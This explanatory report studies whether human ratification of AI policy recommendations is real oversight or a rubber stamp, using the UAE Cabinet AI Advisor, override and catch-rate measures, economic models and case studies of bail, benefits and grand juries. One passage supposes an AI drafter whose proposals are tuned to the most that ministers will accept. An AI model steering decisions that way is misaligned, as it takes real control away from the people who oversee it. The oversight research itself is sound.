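# Testing whether human approval of AI policy recommendations is substantive or a rubber stamp

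## What ratification is and what would make it a rubber stamp

Ratification is the act of turning someone else's proposal into a decision by approving it, done by a person or group with the legal power to decide. Cabinets ratify papers from their ministries, and central bank boards ratify advice from their staff. AI systems now write some of these proposals, and when they do, the human vote is the main reason to call the result legitimate. An outsider will often struggle to tell whether the vote involved any judgment, because a body that approves everything may be careless or may be carefully reviewing excellent advice.

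### The UAE Cabinet's AI Advisor

On 2 September 2026 the United Arab Emirates Cabinet, under Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the system has 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the policies, legislation and programmes before the Cabinet. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They are also to follow up decisions with ministers around the clock. tbreak (2026), a technology site relaying a report credited to the state news agency, adds that the Advisor links each new topic to past Cabinet decisions and presents a final recommendation on it.

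At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from the Advisor and from agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a chain of tasks with little human direction. The stated purposes were continuity and speed. The Arabic account in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026), uses slightly stronger wording, saying that the Cabinet will issue decisions "using" the Advisor. Neither account explains which step the AI performs, or whether ministers vote on each decision issued this way.

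The UAE had announced a similar system before the Advisor. In June 2025 the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed, said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. It would also sit on the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* says the system was meant to support decision-making, analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. It is unclear whether the government began using it on schedule, and the September 2026 announcement does not present the Advisor as its successor. Two months before the reshuffle, Sheikh Mohammed had announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to suggest updates to the law and speed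 up legislation by as much as 70%. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* says people mostly reacted to that plan with astonishment.

Very little is public about how ministers respond to the Advisor, though there are statements of intent. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that "human leads, AI enables" was the guiding principle of a workshop on AI in federal policymaking. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), members of a national experts programme said the Advisor would support ministers without replacing human decision-making. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, added that AI's growing role in policymaking needs clear governance, especially transparency, verification and accountability. These are opinions about how the system ought to run, given nine days after the launch.

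The government does not appear to have published how many recommendations the Advisor has made, how many ministers rejected or amended, or whether ministers see the Advisor's analysis or only its conclusion. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a government-wide strategy for agentic AI and a shared technical platform called FedAI. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) covered that meeting without mentioning the Advisor, so its readers could not tell whether the Advisor had assessed either proposal or what it had recommended.

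### Ratification, drafting, consultation and appeal

The ratifying body is the person or group whose approval turns a recommendation into a decision. Its work is easy to confuse with other stages of the process.

Drafting produces the proposal. The drafter chooses the problem, the options and the wording, and may shape the outcome more than anyone else, but has no power to bind citizens. The US Department of Transportation has turned to AI for help with writing rules at this stage. Consultation gathers views that the decision-maker may set aside, and an "advisory member" of a cabinet has this role despite the title. Appeal comes after a decision, usually because somebody affected by it has complained, and many appeal bodies consider only whether the decision was lawful. Ratification happens when the proposal is complete but does not yet bind anyone, and withholding approval is enough to stop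 it.

The UAE Advisor analyses before the vote, recommends at the vote, and monitors implementation afterwards. If a cabinet relied on it at every stage, the system that made the recommendations would also be the cabinet's source on how well they had worked.

Economists and lawyers distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what is decided. A ratifying body has formal authority by definition, but it may have no real authority.

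### The counterfactual test

An approval is a rubber stamp if the body would have given it whatever the quality of the proposal. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on what the body would have done with a different proposal, and the public record contains only the proposals the body received.

Two boards could each receive 100 sound proposals and approve them all, even if one read them closely and would have rejected a bad one while the other would have signed anything. A perfect approval rate is therefore weak evidence that a body is a rubber stamp. Learning more requires finding out how the body behaves when the quality of proposals varies.

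Taken literally, "whatever the quality" would make hardly any body a rubber stamp, since hardly any cabinet would approve a paper proposing to abolish the cabinet. It is more practical to ask which flaws would change the vote. A board that reliably stopped proposals that break the budget, but never stopped one that rests on a bad forecast, would be a rubber stamp for forecasts.

Rejecting some proposals does not prove that a body is exercising judgment. A body that rejected one proposal in ten by drawing lots would look more discerning than one that rejected none, but its approvals would not depend on the proposals' merits. Substantive ratification requires that approval depend on the merits, and that the people giving it be able to refuse and equipped to recognize when they should.

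### Four conditions

That definition has four conditions: the approver can refuse, has its own information, examines the case, and makes decisions that change with the proposal's merits. The UAE Cabinet is a convenient test case, although the public facts don't establish whether it meets any of them.

A member who can vote no only by risking their career has less power to refuse than a legal veto suggests. UAE ministers have the formal power to refuse, since the Advisor only recommends. But Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that, earlier in 2026, the government announced it would assess ministers for two years partly on how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI. That criterion covers adoption in general, and the government did not say in the announcement that rejecting one of the Advisor's recommendations would lower a minister's assessment,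 but a minister could reasonably wonder whether it would.

Independent information is facts or analysis that reach the body by a route the recommending system does not control. The Advisor draws its recommendations from what Dubai Media Office called "an approved set of inputs and sources". There are good reasons to restrict the inputs, including security, but a fact missing from them will also be missing from the recommendation, and a minister with no other briefing would have no way to notice. UAE ministers have their own ministry staff, so they may well have other briefings. How much of that staff work reaches Cabinet meetings is not public.

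Examination means that somebody with a say in the decision works through the proposal. The meeting on 2 September also dealt with a resolution on driverless vehicles, an AI curriculum for every school, a national ecotourism policy, and the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. Cabinets commonly pass items that committees have already settled, so the long agenda is not evidence of carelessness. It suggests that most of the examination, if there is any, takes place before the meeting and out of public view.

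The last condition, that decisions change with the merits, is the rubber-stamp test stated in reverse. The other conditions are still worth including because an observer can check them in advance, from statutes, staffing and diaries, and because they show what needs repair when a body fails. They also guard against a body meeting the last condition by luck. A board that refuses every proposal over fifty pages will catch some bad ones if bad proposals tend to be long, but it will stop catching them as soon as the drafting system produces shorter proposals.

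A body can easily meet one condition and fail another. In an invented example, a river authority's AI system proposes that new houses stand at least 50 metres from the bank. The system used rainfall records that stop in 2005, and with current records the safe distance would be 120 metres. The authority's board has refused two proposals this year, so its power to refuse is real. It spends an afternoon questioning the cost, the map and the wording of this one, but all its rainfall figures come from the system, and it approves the proposal. It would have approved 20 metres if the records had been worse. The board has power and examines the case, but it lacks information of its own, and its vote does not depend on the merits on the point that matters most. If the board had a hydrologist with current records but spent only four minutes on the proposal, it would have the information without examining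 it, and would approve the same bad rule.

### What one can measure

Several measures help researchers and auditors assess these conditions. The simplest is the override rate (also called the overturn rate), the share of recommendations that the body rejects or materially changes. The catch rate is the share of flawed recommendations that the body rejects or corrects, and the false refusal rate is the share of sound recommendations that it rejects.

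The override rate alone cannot distinguish a panel that catches most flawed recommendations from one that does little better than chance. Suppose two panels each receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are flawed, and each rejects 8, for an override rate of 8%. The first panel rejects 6 flawed recommendations and 2 sound ones, so its catch rate is 60% and its false refusal rate is about 2%. The second rejects 1 flawed recommendation and 7 sound ones, so its catch rate is 10% and its false refusal rate is about 8%, which is close to what it would achieve by rejecting 8 recommendations at random.

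Two other measures show how the recommendation affects the decision. Blind agreement is how often the body's decisions match the recommendation when the body has not seen it. Influence is how often they match when the body has seen it, minus blind agreement. If the first panel reaches the recommended answer 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 92% of the time after seeing it, the influence is 22 percentage points. Influence is neither good nor bad by itself, because good advice should change people's decisions. Large influence is worrying when the catch rate is low, because it means that bad advice is changing their decisions too.

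Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were flawed. Waiting for outcomes is only a limited help, because observers see the outcome of the option the body chose and cannot directly check the one it rejected. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that defendant would have come back for trial. Testers can get around the problem with planted errors, which are flaws they deliberately put into proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, because they then know beforehand what the reviewers should catch.

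### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It can lead to a wrong action, as when a caseworker stops a payment because the system flagged fraud, even though payslips in the same file disprove it. It can also lead to an omission, as when the caseworker does not check a case because the system did not flag it. Omissions are harder to spot in a record, because an unflagged case that nobody examined looks the same as one that somebody examined and found to be in order.

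Automation bias requires that other evidence was available, so the river board did not show it, since it had nothing to check the system's figures against. Agreeing with a system that is usually right is not automation bias either, and may be sensible. A body can also be a rubber stamp without automation bias. Its members might see that a proposal is bad and approve it because they fear the consequences of refusing. More training in how to read AI output would help a caseworker who trusts the system too much, but not a minister who is afraid to refuse.

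### Single cases and policies

Most research on people and algorithmic advice is about decisions on single cases, such as whether to release a defendant on bail or whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. A cabinet or a regulator mostly decides policy, such as a rule, a budget or an interest rate. Findings about single cases may not hold for policy decisions.

A court system makes thousands of bail rulings a year, enough to estimate a modest refusal rate with some confidence, but a government makes far fewer policy decisions. Suppose a cabinet considers 40 AI-prepared proposals in a year and approves them all. A cabinet that tends to refuse 7% of such proposals would still approve all 40 about one year in twenty. Seriously flawed proposals are rarer still. If 2 of the 40 were seriously flawed, a cabinet that catches half of all serious flaws would miss both one year in four. Even complete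 records for the year would do little to distinguish that cabinet from one that catches no flaws.

Groups often make policy decisions, whereas a single judge or caseworker usually decides a case. Group review can help, since one diligent member may be enough to stop a bad proposal, but it can also hurt if each member assumes that another has done the reading. The final vote doesn't show much of how the group reached its decision. On a body such as the board of the Reserve Bank of Australia, which sets interest rates after hearing from staff, a unanimous decision may follow a real argument or none, and a proposal may have changed several times before the vote.

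The hardest difference to handle is that policy decisions, unlike decisions on benefit claims, rarely have a clear right answer. A claimant either meets the legal test for a benefit or does not, even if the facts are in dispute. But the right interest rate depends on how much unemployment one would accept in return for lower inflation, and reasonable people disagree about that. For a policy proposal, "flawed" therefore has to mean something narrower. It can cover mistakes that people with opposite priorities would both want corrected, such as an arithmetic slip, a misstated statute, or an affected group left out of the analysis. Testers can in principle measure how often a minister catches errors of this kind. They cannot test the minister's choices between priorities in the same way, because they cannot plant an error where there is no agreed answer.

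## What theory predicts about bodies that approve nearly everything

A body can sensibly approve nearly everything. Checking a proposal takes time, and when the drafter is usually right, most checks end in the approval the body would have given anyway. Economists modelled this for human bosses and subordinates in the 1990s, and others have since adapted the argument to AI. An older model, of votes on public spending, shows how a body can read every proposal, vote on the merits and still lose control of the outcome. These models make it much harder to infer anything from an approval rate, though none of them is evidence about a real cabinet.

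### Approving without checking

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal, such as a board of directors, who has the right to decide, and an agent, such as a manager, who investigates possible projects and recommends one. At first all the projects look alike, and some are so bad that neither party would choose one blindly. By putting in effort, the agent has probability e of learning what every project is worth. The principal can also put in effort to investigate, and has probability E of learning the same. Her best project is worth B to her. The agent recommends his own favourite, which is worth on average only αB to her, where α measures, from 0 to 1, how far the two want the same thing.

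If the principal's investigation succeeds, she picks her own favourite and overrules any other recommendation. If it fails, she can approve the agent's recommendation (worth αB on average), do nothing (worth zero) or pick blindly (worse than zero). She therefore approves, or "optimally rubber-stamps" in Aghion and Tirole's phrase, which gives the agent real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

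How hard she investigates depends on what the information is worth. She gets B if she is informed and αeB on average if she relies on the agent, so information gains her (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as α and e rise. As an invented example, let B be 1 and let investigating reduce her benefit by E²/2, so that her best choice is E = 1 − αe. Suppose the agent's favourite is also hers with probability α and is otherwise worthless to her. If the agent is informed 90% of the time and shares her preference 80% of the time, she learns the truth in 28% of cases. She overrules only when she is informed and they disagree, which is 5.6% of proposals. If both of the agent's figures rise to 95%, she learns the truth in about 10% of cases and overrules about one proposal in 200. It is then rational for her to approve about nine in ten of the worthless proposals.

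Cabinets face overload and urgency, which both push the result further in this direction. In the same example, a principal who spreads her attention over ten such agents learns the truth about each one's project less than 3% of the time. Urgency discourages checking because investigating delays the benefits of a good project, and if the principal trusts the agent enough, she does not check at all. Sharing the decision can weaken or strengthen checking. Each of several co-owners gets only part of the benefit of checking and is tempted to leave it to the others, but if checking gets much harder the more one person does, several people doing a little each may catch more.

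In the original model, the principal's inattention encourages her agent to work harder, because a human agent who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that some overload is good for an organisation. This benefit mostly disappears when an AI system does the drafting, because its work does not depend on the hope of getting its way. The benefit might remain among the officials who configure the system.

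The argument for approving unread proposals also rests on knowing α. A board that has worked with the same managers for ten years may have a fair idea of it, but a cabinet with a new AI system doesn't, and won't find out if it never checks any proposals. The argument also fails if the drafter might recommend something disastrous. In that case, as Aghion and Tirole point out, even an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence she can verify that rules out the worst projects. A minister with no analysts could exercise this modest power.

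### Better advice and less effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation with both a human decision-maker and an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with some probability and otherwise reports nothing. The organisation chooses which of them has the final say. When the human has it, as a ratifying body does, the human can fall back on the AI's recommendation after learning nothing, so a better recommendation gives the human less reason to learn.

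Athey and colleagues use a quadratic cost of effort as their example, which makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the best option is worth 100 to the organisation and the human's favourite is worth 80, and the human gets half as much satisfaction from the AI's choice as from their own. The human's chance of learning the options is then 1 minus half the AI's success rate.

| AI's success rate | Human's chance of learning the options | Value to the organisation |
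|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 80 |
| 40% | 80% | 72 |
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 100% | 50% | 90 |

An AI that succeeds 40% of the time makes this organisation worse off than having no AI, because the human puts in less effort and that loss is larger than what the AI adds. At 80%, the organisation does as well as it would without AI. If the best AI available succeeded 60% of the time, the organisation would do better not using it.

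This is the basis for the claim that an organisation may prefer a less accurate adviser, but the claim holds only if the human's effort responds strongly to the quality of the advice and the human's goals are fairly close to the organisation's. In the example it also holds only for weak and middling systems, and AI has improved a great deal since 2020. Once the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time, further improvement makes the organisation better off than it was with no AI, even though the human learns the options only 50% to 60% of the time. Athey and colleagues also find cases where the organisation gains from a biased AI whose choices the human dislikes, because the human will work to avoid being stuck with them, though a government seems unlikely to adopt such an AI on purpose.

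The basic model omits cases where the AI gives a confident wrong answer. These errors are the main reason to have a human reviewer, and most recent models include them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a reviewer who would be more accurate than the AI if they did the work themselves. This reviewer may still rationally accept the AI's answer, because a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the effort. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so halving the errors halves the benefit while the effort stays the same. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may delegate everything to the AI and check none of it. A tiny difference in ability can separate them from workers who do the task themselves.

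Paying reviewers for accuracy does not solve the problem. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed to keep reviewers alert rises sharply as AI errors become rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this happens under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the reviewer's output. In the paper's simplest case, getting a reviewer to work at half of full effort takes a reward of 5 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 units when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors in some of the tasks. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and catching one earns a bonus of 10 units, the reviewer works equally hard however accurate the AI is,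 at an average cost of a quarter of a unit per task. This assumes that reviewers can't tell the planted errors from ordinary work. Ministers are not paid per correct vote, but a minister who hopes to gain a reputation for catching mistakes faces the same problem when mistakes are rare.

Even advice that is never wrong can make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor whose patient has one of three conditions. Treatment helps a little in the first (worth 1, probability 30%), does harm in the second (worth −3, probability 60%) and helps a lot in the third (worth 3, probability 10%). Without AI, the doctor runs some tests, and the decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Then the doctor gets an AI that identifies the third condition perfectly but can't tell the other two apart. The doctor treats the patients it flags. Treatment would harm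 two in three of the rest, so the doctor sends them all home untested, including those whom treatment would have helped. The decisions are now worth 0.300 on average, about 17.6% less, but the doctor is better off overall because no longer having to test outweighs the loss.

Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the world has only two possible states, but policy questions nearly always involve more. By the same logic, a cabinet that receives a reliable report that a bill is lawful might stop asking whether the bill is wasteful.

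The effects may also build up over time. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who make better decisions today by relying on accurate AI advice, but who then put in less of the effort that adds to a shared stock of knowledge. If effort is responsive enough and the advice accurate enough, that stock can fall to zero. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the model predicts harm only past a threshold and under particular assumptions, contrary to the popular reading that more precise AI is always worse. In a ministry, the stock of knowledge would be analysts' ability to build a forecast, which a minister would need for a second opinion in ten years' time.

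Experiments support these models only in part. A later experiment on recruiters found the predicted fall in effort under high-quality AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people make less effort when the AI is confident, but that they give its predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrate their own information. The models assume a rational reviewer who does not make this mistake. Real reviewers may therefore check too little and still override too often, which would make a high override rate an even poorer sign of care.

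### The power of whoever writes the proposal

The arguments so far depend on the reviewer lacking information. In Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), voters know exactly what they are voting on and always choose the option they prefer. An agenda setter, such as a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget, writes a single proposal. The voters must either accept it unamended or keep the status quo.

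Suppose a cabinet must set the budget for flood defences, which is now 60 million. Each minister has an ideal figure and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median minister's ideal is 100 million, with as many colleagues wanting more as wanting less. If ministers could propose amendments freely, 100 million would beat any other figure. But the drafter wants to spend as much as possible and proposes 140 million. That is as far from the median minister's ideal as 60 million is, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. Everyone who wants more than 100 million also prefers 140 million to 60 million, so the proposal passes, though one for 141 million would have failed.

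The worse the result of a refusal would be for the cabinet, the larger the budget the drafter can get approved. With a current budget of 90, the most the drafter can get is 110. With a current budget of 20 it is 180, and if refusal would leave no flood defences at all it is 200. In general, the maximum is twice the median minister's ideal budget of 100, minus the status quo, as long as the status quo is below that ideal. If the status quo is 100 or above, nothing larger can pass. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of replacing a bridge, where voters with a bad enough old bridge approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred to spend less.

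These ministers read and understand the proposal, and would have refused a slightly worse one. They approve every proposal they receive because a drafter who knows their preferences never sends one that would fail. Their approval is substantive, yet the outcome can still be 40 million away from what the median minister wants.

An AI drafter would have this effect even without favoring higher spending, if its objective gave flood damage more weight than the ministers do and somebody tuned its proposals to get through. Records of past votes would help to find the point at which ministers start to refuse. According to one press account, the UAE's Advisor links each new topic to past Cabinet decisions, but nothing suggests that anyone uses those links to find the most that ministers will accept.

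Cabinets have more power than the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. They can amend a proposal or send it back, and because they will deal with the same drafter again, they have a reason to refuse a poor proposal now to get a better one next year. The model leaves out these repeated dealings. It applies best when time is short and only one option is offered, so it matters whether an AI system gives ministers one recommendation or several real alternatives.

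### Two bodies with the same override rate

A larger version of the earlier two-panel example shows these effects together. Two bodies each receive 200 proposals, of which 20 are flawed and 180 are sound. Body A examines them and refuses 20, of which 16 are flawed and 4 are sound. Body B refuses 20 at random and happens to get the average result, 2 flawed and 18 sound.

Dividing refusals by proposals received gives the catch rate for the flawed proposals and the false refusal rate for the sound ones.

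| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20/200 = 10% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Catch rate | 16/20 = 80% | 2/20 = 10% |
| False refusal rate | 4/180 = 2.2% | 18/180 = 10% |
| Flawed proposals approved | 4 | 18 |

The override rates match because the rate mixes together three unknowns:

override rate = (share flawed × catch rate) + (share sound × false refusal rate)

Suppose the drafters learn what Body A objects to and fix most of the problems before submission, so that only 2 of the next 200 proposals are flawed. Body A is as careful as before, with the same catch rate and false refusal rate. On average it refuses 1.6 flawed proposals and 4.4 sound ones, 6 in all, so its override rate falls from 10% to 3%. Its refusals also look worse on review, because nearly three-quarters of them are now mistakes, up from a fifth. Body B's drafters have no reason to improve, since Body B is as likely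 to approve a flawed proposal as a sound one. Body B therefore continues to override 10% of proposals and would rank well above Body A in a league table of override rates.

Aghion and Tirole saw this difficulty in 1997. They suggested measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warned that the count needs correcting for self-censorship, when an agent holds back a project he knows will not go through. They did not explain how to make the correction. They also describe bosses who knowingly approve minor proposals they would not have chosen, to encourage initiative, so some approvals that look like rubber stamps in the record are deliberate.

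Drafters who anticipate refusals may also fix only the flaws that the body catches. Suppose the 16 flaws that Body A caught were all budget errors and the 4 it missed were all bad forecasts. A drafter who studied the refusals might remove the budget errors and leave the bad forecasts in. Of the next 200 proposals, 4 would be flawed, and Body A would catch none of them. It would still refuse about 4 sound proposals, for an override rate of 2.2%. An outsider would find that very hard to distinguish from the 3% it had when the drafters fixed nearly everything. Yet its catch rate would have fallen from 80% to zero without any change in how it works. A catch rate therefore depends on both the body and the kinds of flaws it faces, and an auditor who quotes one should say which kinds.

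An override rate above zero shows that the body can refuse proposals, at least on the subjects where it has done so. If an auditor has a separate estimate of how many proposals are flawed, the override rate also limits what the catch rate and false refusal rate can be. For example, a body that receives 20 flawed proposals and refuses only 6 proposals in total cannot have a catch rate above 30%. If it refuses 40, at least 20 of those were sound, so its false refusal rate is at least 11%.

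Without that estimate, a very low override rate shows only that the body rarely refuses sound proposals. It is compatible with any catch rate, whether the body is a cabinet or an American grand jury, which hardly ever refuses a prosecutor. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because the drafts may have improved, the drafters may have learned what the body overlooks, or its members may have stopped reading. Earlier drafts would help separate these explanations by showing which flaws the drafters removed and whether they did so because the body had objected.

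## Override rates in systems already in use

Officials who receive algorithmic recommendations reject anywhere from fewer than 1% to about 70% of them, depending on the system and the kind of case. Neither extreme is good evidence of how carefully they review. Interviews with judges and court staff help to explain why, as does the history of American grand juries, which approved nearly everything for years and then, in one city, began to refuse.

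### New York's arraignment judges

After an arrest in New York City, agency staff interview the person and calculate a score from 0 to 25 for how likely they are to return to court. The Release Assessment converts the score into one of three recommendations to the judge: release on recognizance (a promise to return, with no other conditions), consider all options, or do not release on recognizance. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The assessment recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people, and judges granted it to 63%.

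The override rates below are 100% minus the rates at which judges' decisions matched the recommendation. They leave out the 4% of cases where the recommendation was to consider all options, advice that no decision could contradict.

| Most serious charge | Override rate when the advice was to release | Override rate when the advice was not to release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
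| Misdemeanour | 17% | 25% |

In violent felony cases, judges very often overrode advice to release and almost never overrode advice against it, a difference that a single citywide rate would hide. When they rejected advice to release in these cases, they set bail or ordered detention more often than they chose supervised release (41% of cases against 29%).

Goh and colleagues think many of these departures are mistakes. Under New York law, judges should base the decision on whether the person will return to court, and a validation study found that 92% of people charged with violent felonies who were recommended for release and then released attended every court date. Judges also seem to count some facts twice, because they were less likely to follow advice to release people with past convictions or no current address, although the score already includes criminal history and housing. In violent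 felony cases with advice to release, judges released 26% of Black people and 43% of white people on recognizance. The gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 9 after controlling for other differences between the cases.

The 92% describes only people who were out of jail before trial, a selective labels problem that weakens the case against the judges. The statute also lists factors that the assessment leaves out, so some departures may reflect a lawful reason that the score could not include. The gap is large enough that the judges are probably too harsh on average, but the data can't show which departures were errors.

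These figures also can't show whether the judges looked at the recommendation, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge. A decision can match the recommendation without being influenced by it. Bronx judges followed advice to release in 72% of nonviolent felony cases, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But they were also the most likely to release people against the assessment's advice, doing so in a third of nonviolent felony cases and half of misdemeanour cases. Bronx judges may release more people than their colleagues do, whatever the assessment recommends. If so, they would often agree with advice to release even without seeing it, and the assessment might have no influence on them.

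Judges also treated defendants with the same recommendation differently. Everyone with a score of 19 or above is recommended for release, but in violent felony cases judges released 39% of those with the top score of 25 and only 17% of those with scores from 19 to 22. They must have been responding to the score itself or to the facts behind it.

### Low rates in Poland and Spain

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The program took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen after an interview. The program then added up points and proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change. Counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures published in 2015, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska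 cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The share stayed below 4% while the program was in use.

Changing a profile took more work than accepting it. Only counsellors who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so even a short justification was a real burden. Still, 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile, though they did so very rarely.

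The official rate also misses much of what counsellors did. The form had no answer for homelessness, so one counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or poor job-seeking skills, depending on what she took the real obstacle to be. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes some clerks who treated the computer as the decision-maker, others who treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and others who adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that staff used these quiet workarounds but were reluctant to correct the computer openly, even when they were critical of it. If a counsellor steers the answers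 until the program proposes the "right" profile, the record shows an approval even though she has exercised judgment, perhaps badly.

Counsellors could not have corrected the biggest problem with the Polish system, which was how the ministry designed the scoring formula. The ministry tuned it so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle profile and 20% into each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. It did no statistical analysis of what help people needed, and it kept the formula secret until a court ordered disclosure in 2016. The targets were a policy choice about how to divide a limited budget. Counsellors reviewed only individual results of that choice, so even a much higher override rate would have left it in place. Testing whether human approval of the policy was substantive would require looking at whoever approved the formula, and the ministry had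 not told parliament about the target shares.

Poland's government withdrew profiling in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in statute which personal data the system could use. The ruling was based on that procedural defect, so we can't infer from the withdrawal whether the counsellors' 99% approval was reasonable.

Two Spanish systems have similarly low rates. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as a prisoner reoffending or breaking the terms of a release, and the estimates inform decisions on leave and parole. Staff changed 3.2% of assessments, according to Catalan justice department figures reported in 2021. RisCanvi dates from 2009 and was still in use in 2024, when the auditing group Eticas published a critical outside audit of it.

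Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, which determines how much protection she gets. In a 2022 audit, Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so any case in which an officer thought it was too high also counted as agreement. The interior ministry replaced the system with a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

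A rule that only lets officers raise the risk level may well be sensible, since underestimating the danger can lead to a death. But it means a 5% override rate can't be compared with RisCanvi's 3% or with either column of the New York table.

### Grand juries before and after August 2025

An American prosecutor normally needs a grand jury's approval to charge someone with a serious federal crime. The grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, hears the prosecutor's evidence and usually nothing from the defence. If at least 12 jurors find probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, they issue an indictment. The prosecutor therefore drafts the charges, and the grand jury decides whether to ratify them.

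Critics have long called grand juries rubber stamps, and federal data seem to support them. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, there were about 162,000 federal prosecutions in 2010, and prosecutors dropped 11 cases because a grand jury would not indict. Refusals were extremely rare, though the true rate was somewhat higher than 11 in 162,000. The 162,000 prosecutions include minor cases that never needed a grand jury, and the 11 dropped cases probably leave out those that prosecutors took back to a grand jury after a refusal.

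In the summer of 2025, federal prosecutors in Washington began seeking felony charges over fairly minor confrontations with federal officers, and grand juries repeatedly refused to indict. Prosecutors failed three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom they accused of assaulting an FBI agent. They also failed to get a felony indictment of Sean Dunn, who had thrown a sandwich at a border agent. They then charged both defendants with misdemeanours, which do not require a grand jury, and trial juries acquitted both that autumn.

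The grand jury's powers and the standard of proof were the same in August 2025 as a year earlier, but the cases had changed. Prosecutors, like other drafters who anticipate refusals, had usually brought charges they expected a grand jury to approve. When they brought weaker cases, at least some jurors were willing and able to refuse. An auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier approval rate that grand juries could not say no.

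The grand jurors may instead have refused because they objected to the federal government's deployment of agents and troops in their city. This is hard to tell because grand jury deliberations are secret. The acquittals don't settle it either, because the trial jurors came from the same city. If politics was the reason, the refusals still show that grand jurors can refuse in practice, but they are weaker evidence that approval depends on the merits.

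The refusals also show little about how grand jurors handle flaws that are harder to see. Jurors can easily judge whether throwing a sandwich deserves a felony charge, but if they hear only from the prosecutor, they would have much more trouble noticing that a laboratory had mishandled a sample. For a cabinet that approves nearly everything, the most informative time to watch is probably just after the drafting changes, for example through a new model or new instructions, because the quality of proposals is most likely to shift then.

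### Judges who do not use the advice

An official can depart from a recommendation without reading it, and many judges in Pennsylvania had not read theirs. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in July 2020. The tool estimates the risk that a defendant will be convicted again. If the risk is low or high, the judge's sentencing form shows "Additional Information" to suggest that the judge order a background report on the defendant. If the risk is typical, the form shows "NA".

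Of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed in depth, only two consulted the tool regularly, and neither could recall it ever affecting whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The state sentencing commission's own analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they were probably more interested in such tools than their colleagues, so actual use may be even lower.

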